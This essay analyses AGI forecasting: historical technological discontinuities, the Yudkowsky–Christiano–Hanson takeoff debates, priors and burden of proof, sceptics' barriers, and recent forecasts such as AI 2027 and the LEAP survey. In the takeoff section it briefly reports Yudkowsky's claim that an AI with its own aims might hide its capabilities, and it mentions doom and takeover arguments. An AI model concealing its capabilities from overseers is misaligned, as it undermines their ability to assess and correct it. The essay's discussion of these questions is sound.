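### How often does technology jump?

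In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and rises by 2 units a year. If a new machine scores 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress and large if it equals more. It counts a discontinuity as robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

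AI Impacts first thought that jumps in technological progress were very rare. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress each. It finds no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

The group found more cases when it looked harder. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperature at which materials superconduct. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress in at least one trend. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. Such jumps appeared in 32 per cent of the trends, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, so that figure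 is more like an upper bound for technology in general.

These numbers also depend on the curve used to extend the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

In *Added techprior database*, Nuño Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to avoid picking likely cases of discontinuity. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the sample and far above the rate AI Impacts had started from.

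Sempere's judgements are looser, although his sample is fairer. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies in detail and confirmed a jump in only three. He lists the transistor among his twelve big jumps, yet computing power per dollar kept growing at about the old rate when the modern type of transistor appeared in 1959. Sempere himself guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of his big jumps.

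After that correction, he and Grace roughly agree. Grace found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of a trend, or 0.1 per cent a year. Sempere estimated that about 10 per cent of technologies have a jump of this kind, with a chance of about 1 per cent a year for those that do, which also comes to 0.1 per cent a year. Over twenty years, that is about 2 per cent. For AI he tentatively raised the figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, which over twenty years gives

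0.3 × (1 − 0.98^20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent. He didn't claim to have a principled basis for this adjustment.

Even the 10 per cent estimate covers a jump at any point in twenty years of AI progress, so a jump at the particular point where AI becomes general should be less likely. Anyone who thinks a jump at that point is likely needs a reason why general intelligence differs from ships and superconductors.

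### From apes to people

The best-known reason to expect a jump comes from human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, bigger brains mostly gave animals a better memory or a few more instincts. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and only our line went on to do mathematics and build spacecraft.

Yudkowsky relies heavily on this case in his exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the exchange, reports that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and people. Only the second increase produced a species that could take over the planet. The essay also tries to put the change on AI's timescale. Seven million years is 1.4 per cent of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 per cent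 of AI's seventy-year history is about a year. The essay calls this comparison very forced.

AI Impacts objects that evolution favoured animals that survived and got on with their group, not animals that could do physics. By that standard, it isn't clear that early humans were much further ahead of other hominids than those hominids were of other animals. A process can produce a sudden change in a trait it isn't selecting for. Christiano makes the same objection. Developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make their systems useful, so if a small change would make a product ten times better, somebody has probably already made it. The essay compares chimpanzees to a company that has brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Sales would rise sharply once the company set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

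AI Impacts also doubts that the difference lies mainly in individual brains, because language lets people build on each other's discoveries. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no algebra. Most of what impresses us about humans in this comparison accumulated later through culture, although something about human brains had to make that accumulation possible.

Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees are of little use because they aren't general, and that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals happened to produce human brains general enough to design a nuclear power station. He concedes that the curve of capability growth should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality directly, but he doesn't think this shows that a nearly general system must come before a general one.

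That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain of a smooth path, but it gives little support to the claim that a jump is likely, because the concession removes the main similarity between evolution and AI development. Culture weakens the comparison further. If much of the human advantage came from access to what other people know, language models have had that access since pretraining began, and their ability to use it has grown from one model to the next.

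If adding hardware greatly increases intelligence, developers won't leave it until the end. They already use enormous amounts of hardware, and will still be doing so when they approach general ability. This counts against a related argument for a jump, which is that if a somewhat larger brain makes such a difference, a developer who adds hardware might suddenly get much more intelligence.

### One simple algorithm

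A jump would also be more likely if intelligence rests on one simple idea. Deutsch thinks that a single idea about how minds create explanations may be all that is missing. AI Impacts lists other reasons to suspect something similar. Evolution arrived at human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental moves that Go requires may be most of what people need for many other intellectual tasks. Deep learning may also already be the algorithm for general intelligence, needing only more hardware and some adjustment. In that case, the main insight has already been found, and the remaining progress looks more gradual.

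AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument needs evidence that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Yudkowsky's favourite examples are meant to show that technologies sometimes arrive in a jump. There was no slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one, and the Wright brothers didn't succeed by making an earlier, failed aeroplane four times larger. He thinks the first AI to transform the world will come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to GPT-3.

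Nuclear weapons are the best available example of a jump in capability. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But the bomb used a new source of energy, was very expensive to develop and depended on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material. Nobody has identified a critical mass for intelligence. It is also unclear whether early nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to cause an explosion, so even this jump depends on the measure used.

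The Wright brothers are a weak example of a jump. Their 1903 aeroplane flew a few hundred feet at about 30 miles an hour, and nobody flew across the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. They did go from no powered flight to some, but every new kind of machine makes a leap like that, so AI Impacts leaves such leaps out of its count. The missing idea in Deutsch's account could similarly first appear as a program that creates new explanations, but poor ones.

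### Thousands of good parts

Yudkowsky defended what he called "FOOM", in which one AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as putting the timescale at "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, argued the opposite case in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008 and later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

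Hanson restated his view in a 2014 blog post, where he wrote that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks on average. He argued that a brain does those tasks by combining many well-honed modules, as software does with its libraries. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so nobody could improve the whole system by changing one part. In his years as a researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and getting many details right had mattered more.

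Hanson thinks superintelligence will turn out to be thousands of inventions in thousands of places, as industry did. He asks readers to imagine someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. That person might wrongly picture a single blacksmith forging it in his workshop.

He mainly disputed the explosive growth predicted to follow general AI, because he couldn't see how one small project would out-innovate the rest of the world. But his premise about modules also applies to how general AI arrives. If general ability is a large collection of separate skills, it can only build up piece by piece.

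In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer and colleague of Garfinkel's, describes another possibility, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". This is a large and growing set of specialised systems that includes the services for developing new services. If a shipping firm needed a program to check customs forms in Vietnamese, one service would gather examples, another would train a model, and a third would test it. The set as a whole would be general because it could produce whatever specialist somebody asked for next, and no single system in it would have to be a general mind.

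Garfinkel summarised the reasons for this view in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. In 2020, it was easier to make a separate system for each Atari game than one system for all of them. Growing economies tend to divide labour more finely, and the cells of larger organisms specialise more. Developers who worry about safety would also have a reason to prefer narrow systems.

Hanson and Drexler both assume that specialised parts can work together well enough. Peter Voss, who founded the AI company Aigo.ai, disagrees in Towards Data Science's *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*. He argues that developers of narrow systems use whatever design suits the problem, so their programs store knowledge in incompatible ways and nobody can combine them into one mind. He says most of them also lack abilities a general system needs, such as learning on the spot from a single example, and that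 developers can't just add these abilities later. He adds that companies make more money in the short run by solving particular problems.

Voss is right about programs like Stockfish and a tax calculator, which would gain nothing from being combined. His objection is less of a problem for Drexler, whose services only have to pass work to each other, as a translator and a lawyer can. It doesn't apply to the scaling hypothesis, in which a single network learns all the skills and nobody joins finished systems together.

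### A slightly worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes a case for gradual arrival that doesn't depend on modules. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the world. General AI would therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed.

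Competition is another reason to expect this. AI Impacts imagines that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers stuck at 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump when they succeeded, but value for money wouldn't, because the new guns would be so expensive. AI Impacts doesn't know how well history supports this argument.

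Christiano also put his view as a prediction that people can check: the world's output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, or about 2.8 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years means about 19 per cent a year, which everyone would notice. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his estimate that AI too weak to double output in a year might still raise it by half, probably some years earlier. He isn't certain of any of this and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

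Yudkowsky replied that the economy is a bad place to look for warning signs. Governments can keep a useful product off the market for years, so AI could become dangerous before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car. An AI with aims of its own might also hide how capable it was. Both replies weaken Christiano's test more than his theory, because weaker systems could exist, and developers could know about them, without much effect on the world's output.

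Yudkowsky also argues that progress can be steady on a measure people identify only afterwards and still surprise everyone, and this reply is harder to answer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 changes the whole of society. A historian could later draw a smooth curve through both years, but a forecaster at the time would have needed to know which measure to plot and which value on it mattered.

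### Which predictions came true?

Some of these claims now have a record. The table compares them with how things stood in the autumn of 2026.

| Who | Prediction or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | AI that uses Cyc, a large database of hand-written common-sense facts, will come well before AI that can use ordinary writing | Wrong. Language models learned from ordinary writing |
| Hanson | No single project will leave everyone else far behind | Right so far. On ARC-AGI-3, an Anthropic model led in March 2026 and an OpenAI model in September |
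| Drexler | Specialised systems may do most of the work | Mostly wrong so far, though models now write specialised programs as they need them |
| Voss | Developers can't bolt missing abilities on | Partly wrong. Search tools, notes and compaction have all helped, but lasting learning is still missing |
| Christiano | Weaker versions will come first and will matter | Right so far |
| Christiano | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Not yet tested |
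| Yudkowsky | General ability depends more on a few insights about design than on a library of separately built skills | Largely right about breadth |
| Yudkowsky | The first real AI will probably come from a small group, not a large industry | Wrong so far |

Hanson's mistake about Cyc was serious because it followed from his theory. If intelligence is a stock of modules that people have to build or collect, then a database that people had been filling by hand for decades should have been a good start. He also dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Nobody has reached human-level intelligence in every area that way, but developers have come much closer than his view allowed.

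In 2017, a company that wanted to translate contracts, sort complaints and complete lines of code would normally have used three systems, each trained for its own task. One language model can now do all three. Specialised systems are still better at chess and protein folding, so Drexler's economic argument retains some force. His definition of general capability has held up better than his forecast. When a language model is given an unfamiliar board game and writes a search program to play it, it is developing a new specialised service, though Drexler didn't expect one general model to do this.

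Hanson can still argue that a network's skills are many and separate, like the quanta Michaud and colleagues propose. If they are, he was right about what general ability consists of, but wrong that people would have to build each part themselves. Developers found a single procedure that produces thousands of these skills, and improving it improves many of them together, which Hanson had said couldn't happen.

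Yudkowsky was right about that but wrong about the years leading up to general AI. He expected useful toys and interesting specialists until somebody found the secret. Instead, developers have sold a series of systems that are general in some respects and poor in others, each a little better than the last. GPT-3 with more parameters and more training was worth a great deal of money. He can reply that none of these is the system he had in mind, and that the jump is still to come. That is consistent with what he wrote, but it means the record so far can't count in favour of his jump either.

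### Leaps on single tests, steadiness overall

Whether progress has been smooth depends on the measure. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the standard set-up rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months. The best score on Epoch AI's index has meanwhile risen steadily, by about 14 points a year.

On this index, a discontinuity in general AI progress would be a jump of about 140 points in one step. That equals ten years of progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts. Nothing close to that has happened, since the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points and took three and a half years. The ARC-AGI-3 score is weak evidence either way, because the test was only six months old and there was no earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

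Older records show the same mixture. AI Impacts looked at the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. The best evidence for jumps comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky cites as a sudden improvement on earlier Go programs, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. So progress in narrow fields does sometimes jump, and averaging over many fields hides those jumps.

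The steady line doesn't rule out jumps on individual tests, because an average over dozens of tests will look smooth even if each one jumps in a different month. The line may also be steady because spending has grown steadily. GPT-3 had ten times as many weights as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced only a few months before, yet its error in predicting text was about what the trend relating error to model size implied. If developers suddenly spent a hundred times as much, or stopped spending, the line could bend sharply without any change in the nature of intelligence.

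### A jump from the last missing ability

The most plausible way for general capability to jump is through gradual improvements that cross a threshold, without any secret ingredient. Aeroplanes got a little faster and flew a little further every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were much faster than ships, and the 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts estimates that the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

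Holding down a job requires several abilities at once, and an AI system may become far better than people at some of them before it has them all. AI Impacts calls this possibility uneven skills. For example, by the time a self-driving car is safe enough to go everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Today's models are already better than most people at recalling facts and writing code, but they lack lasting memory. If memory were the only thing missing, the first system to have it would do the job extraordinarily well from its first day.

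AI Impacts answers that people can supply the skills an AI system still lacks, as drivers already do when they let a computer choose the route. Much of the benefit then arrives early, so the later jump is smaller. This is a good answer for many skills but, as AI Impacts grants, not all. A driver can't borrow a computer's reaction time, for example. People who supply the memory and judgement a model lacks also slow it to their own pace, as the people who review Claude's code at Anthropic do.

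A jump of this kind needn't be a surprise. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a missile must travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. For general AI, the equivalent would be to track the abilities that lag furthest behind, regardless of how the best scores change.

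The comparison with the Atlantic is imperfect because an ocean has a single width, while jobs differ greatly in how much lasting memory they need. If memory improves gradually, AI will be ready for work that needs a week of it well before work that needs a year. Each occupation could then see a jump while the total across occupations rises fairly smoothly. That total would jump only if memory went from almost nothing to a human level in one step. The experiment by Lin and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it, which looks more like gradual improvement, with a slightly worse version of memory coming first.

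## Who bears the burden of explanation?

None of the mechanisms discussed so far is certain to produce general AI, and none has clearly failed, so people on each side tend to say the other must prove its case. In 2021 a reader called Souf, commenting on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, described AGI within fifty years as an "extraordinary claim" and asked why anyone should give it a probability of tens of per cent instead of millionths of a per cent. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that nobody has conclusive evidence either way, so his real answer was the prior, the probability a person gives to something before looking at the evidence.

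In a debate, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim. A forecaster who says that AGI will arrive by 2035 owes the others a reason, and so does a critic who says that it won't arrive this century. Somebody who says only "you haven't convinced me" doesn't. But a lack of proof that AGI is near doesn't show that it isn't, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. A critic who concludes that AGI isn't near has therefore made a claim of her own and owes a reason for it.

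The evidential burden is the amount of evidence needed to move someone from her prior to the conclusion. It can be very different for two people who both reason correctly.

### The same evidence, different priors

Suppose a new result is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AGI was near had odds of 1:9. By Bayes' rule, these become 4:9, or 31 per cent. For someone who started at 1 per cent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is only 4 per cent. The table continues the calculation for further results of the same strength, assuming they are independent.

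| Prior | After one result | After three results | Results needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 88% | 2 |
| 1% | 4% | 39% | 4 |
| A millionth of 1% | 4 millionths of 1% | 64 millionths of 1% | 14 |

The first two people agree about how strong the evidence is, but after one result, one of them thinks AGI soon is a serious possibility and the other thinks it's very unlikely. If each accuses the other of ignoring the evidence, both are mistaken, because their disagreement comes from their priors.

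Alexander started from 50–50, which he called the stupidest possible prior. He wouldn't use it for faster-than-light travel, which seems physically impossible, but he knew of no such objection to AGI. He thought trend lines, expert opinion and prediction markets all raised the probability.

Laplace's rule of succession is a slightly less stupid way to get a prior. If something hasn't happened in N years, the rule gives the chance that it won't happen in the next n years either as

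(N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

AI research began with a summer workshop in 1956 and has gone 70 years without producing AGI. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 22 per cent chance of AGI in the next 20 years. Counting from 2012 instead, when deep learning took off, raises the figure to 57 per cent. The rule also implausibly implies that people at the 1956 workshop should have given AGI a 50 per cent chance within a year. So it can't settle what the prior should be, but it does suggest that a millionth of a per cent is a bold claim rather than a cautious default. Anyone who starts that low needs a reason, such as a law of physics that would prevent AGI.

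Expert forecasts seem to be a weak basis for a prior. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the forecasts of five kinds of expert and concludes that none seems especially reliable, so they can neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had already failed.

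### Drifting continents and moonshine

Scientists have sometimes been wrong to reject a claim because it lacked a mechanism. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of the same reptile are found on both sides of the South Atlantic. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak, but the continents had drifted apart as Wegener proposed.

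Most geologists rejected continental drift until the 1960s, when surveys of the ocean floor showed new crust forming at ridges and spreading outwards. The missing mechanism was only part of the reason they rejected it. The historian Naomi Oreskes points out in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them.

So a claim can deserve belief before anyone can explain it, if there is enough other evidence. But Wegener had evidence of something that had already happened, and forecasters have no such evidence of AGI. Their nearest equivalents are trend lines and the partial generality of current systems. Wegener was also badly wrong about speed. He thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. He relied on poor measurements of longitude and had no sound theory of the cause,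 which might have helped him notice the error. His mistake is a reason for caution about forecasting a date for AGI without a mechanism.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake in September 1933. He told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason to think so, because experimenters were firing protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

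Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of another route. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one hit it, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 rounds there would be 2^80 reactions, or about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and his own experiments didn't find one. Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

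Rutherford correctly explained the barrier to the method he had in mind, but he wrongly treated it as a barrier to every method. A critic who shows that text prediction alone can't produce some ability makes the same mistake if she concludes that developers won't produce it. Szilard's mechanism was missing one part, but he could say exactly what that part had to do, and people could look for it by testing the elements one by one. He was in a much better position than a forecaster who expects somebody to stumble on a missing part that nobody can describe. Even so, Szilard couldn't have said in 1933 whether finding the part would take five years or fifty.

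Both stories are famous because the doubters lost, so retold cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how often sceptics are wrong. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that no known process could give off so much heat and so little radiation. Other laboratories couldn't reliably repeat the result, and the physicists were right.

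### Do sceptics owe a mechanism too?

Whether someone bears the burden of explanation depends on what they claim. Someone who says that today's models lack lasting memory needs only a test result, but someone who says that models will never have it must explain why no training method or added component could supply it.

Some sceptics accept this and name a barrier. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, argues that AGI is out of reach until models can learn from video, one of the obstacles on Bouchard's list. The post grants that people will solve this eventually, but objects that anyone who simply assumes the sub-problems will be solved might as well assume the same about AGI itself. That is fair, since "somebody will solve it" gives no date. But we can't tell how long a problem will take just from the fact that it is unsolved, so the barrier doesn't support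 the post's stronger claim that AGI is "technologically impossible" for now.

A more thorough sceptical case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which lists ten things that must all happen for AI to do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They include inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots, expanding chip production and avoiding a war that derails progress. The paper gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and the product is 0.4 per cent.

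The great merit of a forecast like this is that readers know exactly what to dispute. Its weakness is that errors in the same direction multiply. If the chance of failure at every step were half as large, the answer would be about 12 per cent, thirty times higher. People who break an event into many steps may also overlook ways round a step, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecast's defenders say they allowed for this and that their probabilities already reflect correlations between the steps. That may be true, but a reader who is slightly more optimistic at each step will still arrive at a much higher probability.

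Sceptics and believers should also face the same standard of testability. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI trained by current methods will have alien aims and kill everyone. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but none that people can test on earlier systems. They have a stake in this, because critics say their company's work will destroy the world.

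A reader objected that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument doesn't need an experiment. Szilard's argument was a good one of this kind. Its arithmetic of doubling was never in doubt, but its premise that some element gives off enough neutrons needed an experiment. Arguments about AI usually have a premise that needs testing too. A claim that machines will get stuck just short of general intelligence is also no easier to test than the claim about doom if nothing about weaker systems could show whether it is right.

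### What happened to the named barriers?

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense made of questions like the one about the councilmen, the demonstrators and the permit. He designed it so that access to a large body of English text might not help much. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent of the questions right, when guessing would have got about half. By 2019, language models trained on a large body of English text were getting around 90 per cent.

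Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepted that machines had passed the test but denied that they had acquired common sense. Two years earlier, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally mixes a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Later models continue that story correctly.

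LeCun gave an even clearer example in January 2022, when he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year.

Marcus did better with predictions about general weaknesses. Before GPT-4 came out, he predicted that it would still make things up and wouldn't be AGI, and he was right on both counts. In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI in 2029 would fail at least three of these five tasks:

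- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The kitchen looks like his safest item and the novel perhaps his least safe. Musk didn't take the bet, but it is a good model for other sceptics, because anyone offering such a bet has to state in advance what would count against them.

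Even people without a theory of the barrier have been too cautious in forecasting how AI would do on particular tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent.

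AI has overcome most of the supposed barriers that people turned into specific tests, often quickly. Complaints about its unreliability and lack of lasting memory have held up longer. A sceptic can reasonably say that a test was only a rough stand-in for the ability she cared about, but if she says so every time, no result could ever count against her. Believers have a poor record too, since none of Simon's and Minsky's dated forecasts came true on time.

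### Acting on a modest probability

People who expect AGI soon can also reply that they don't need to be confident. One of Alexander's readers, DYoshida, complained that people making this argument talk as if AGI within ten years were nearly certain, then retreat when challenged to saying that even a small chance of disaster is worth studying. Once the challenger agrees, DYoshida said, they go back to talking as before.

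The retreat is legitimate if the person gives up the confident forecast as well. A plan is worth its cost when

probability of the danger × share of the harm the plan would prevent × size of the harm > cost of the plan

Suppose the harm would be 100 units. Preparations that cost 1 unit and prevent a fifth of the harm are worthwhile if its probability is above 5 per cent. A long halt to AI development that costs 30 units and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile only if the probability is above 60 per cent. In the earlier example, the person at 31 per cent should therefore support the preparations and oppose the halt, and the person at 4 per cent should oppose both. These numbers are invented, and a large enough harm would justify the halt at a much lower probability. But they illustrate why the claim that preparing is worthwhile needs much less support than the claim that general AI will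 arrive by 2030.

Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against this kind of caution. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the early work will still have produced useful expertise and ways of testing AI. But money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from new competitors. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early can justify almost any amount of precaution.

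It's hard to prepare for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. Safety methods designed for language models might be useless for whatever replaces them. Sarma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending general capacities that should be useful however AGI arrives, such as technical staff in government and monitoring of what AI can do. Precaution can therefore justify a plan at a lower probability of AGI, but the more specific the plan, the more its supporters have to explain about where the capability will come from.

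### Five questions for a forecast

These arguments suggest a short test that works for optimistic and sceptical forecasts alike:

1. Does it define the target well enough for people to agree on whether it has happened?
2. Does it name the source of the new capability, or of the barrier?
3. Does it list the main obstacles, or the main ways round the barrier?
4. Does it make predictions that people can check before the final date?
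5. Does it say what would make the forecaster change her mind?

A forecast can fail some of these and still turn out to be right. But the more of them it fails, the more its readers have to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. It mainly forecasts two milestones. The first is an "automated coder," which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The second, a demanding version of AGI, is a "top-expert-dominating AI," which is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

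In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for the stronger system about a year and a half earlier. The reasons they gave included new time horizons from METR and how impressed Kokotajlo was by Claude Opus 4.6.

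In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

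which ends in about May 2028. Present uplift is uncertain, because it comes partly from surveys of staff who may flatter their tools. But even at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date moves only to the spring of 2030. Doubling the doubling time to ten months has about the same effect.

The group also makes forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same answer. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

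The forecasts do well on the test's first question, and they also attribute the new capability to a source: more computation combined with AI that does more and more of the research. They give less attention to the obstacles. Lifland allows extra time for data shortages and unnoticed flaws in the model. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, worries that unreliable judgement and poor alignment could hold AI coders back, and he lowers the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. The August update doesn't explain how AI will acquire lasting memory. It relies on faster research to supply whatever is missing between excellent coding and general ability, and this step has the least evidence behind it.

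The group answers the fourth question best. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out one specific story in detail is still valuable, even if the story is unlikely. The detail gives people a lot to check. In August the forecasters estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. They also listed misses, such as the Chinese government's merger of the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario but hasn't happened in reality as far as they know.

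The AI Futures Project's forecasters explain what changed their minds after each revision, and anyone can put different numbers into their online model. But their forecasts also depend on priors, which can differ even between two people who share a model and the same data. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree, Lifland answered on the project's blog that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference was probably "pure vibes-level".

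The forecasts are now also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible, since a government could slow development for reasons unrelated to the technology. But it means that if developers slow down and 2028 passes without an automated coder, nobody will be able to say for certain that the forecast was wrong.

### The experts' median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human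 labour.

People will quote the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the panel didn't quite say that. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median year of 2050 applies only if that happens, as do a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
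|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The definition is precise, but the question is about what panellists will agree on, and their agreement may lag behind what AI can do. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to similar wording in an earlier question. A reader replied that researchers often ask what other people think because it encourages honest answers. That is a good reason in a survey about embarrassing habits, but a weaker one when the aim is to predict when something will happen.

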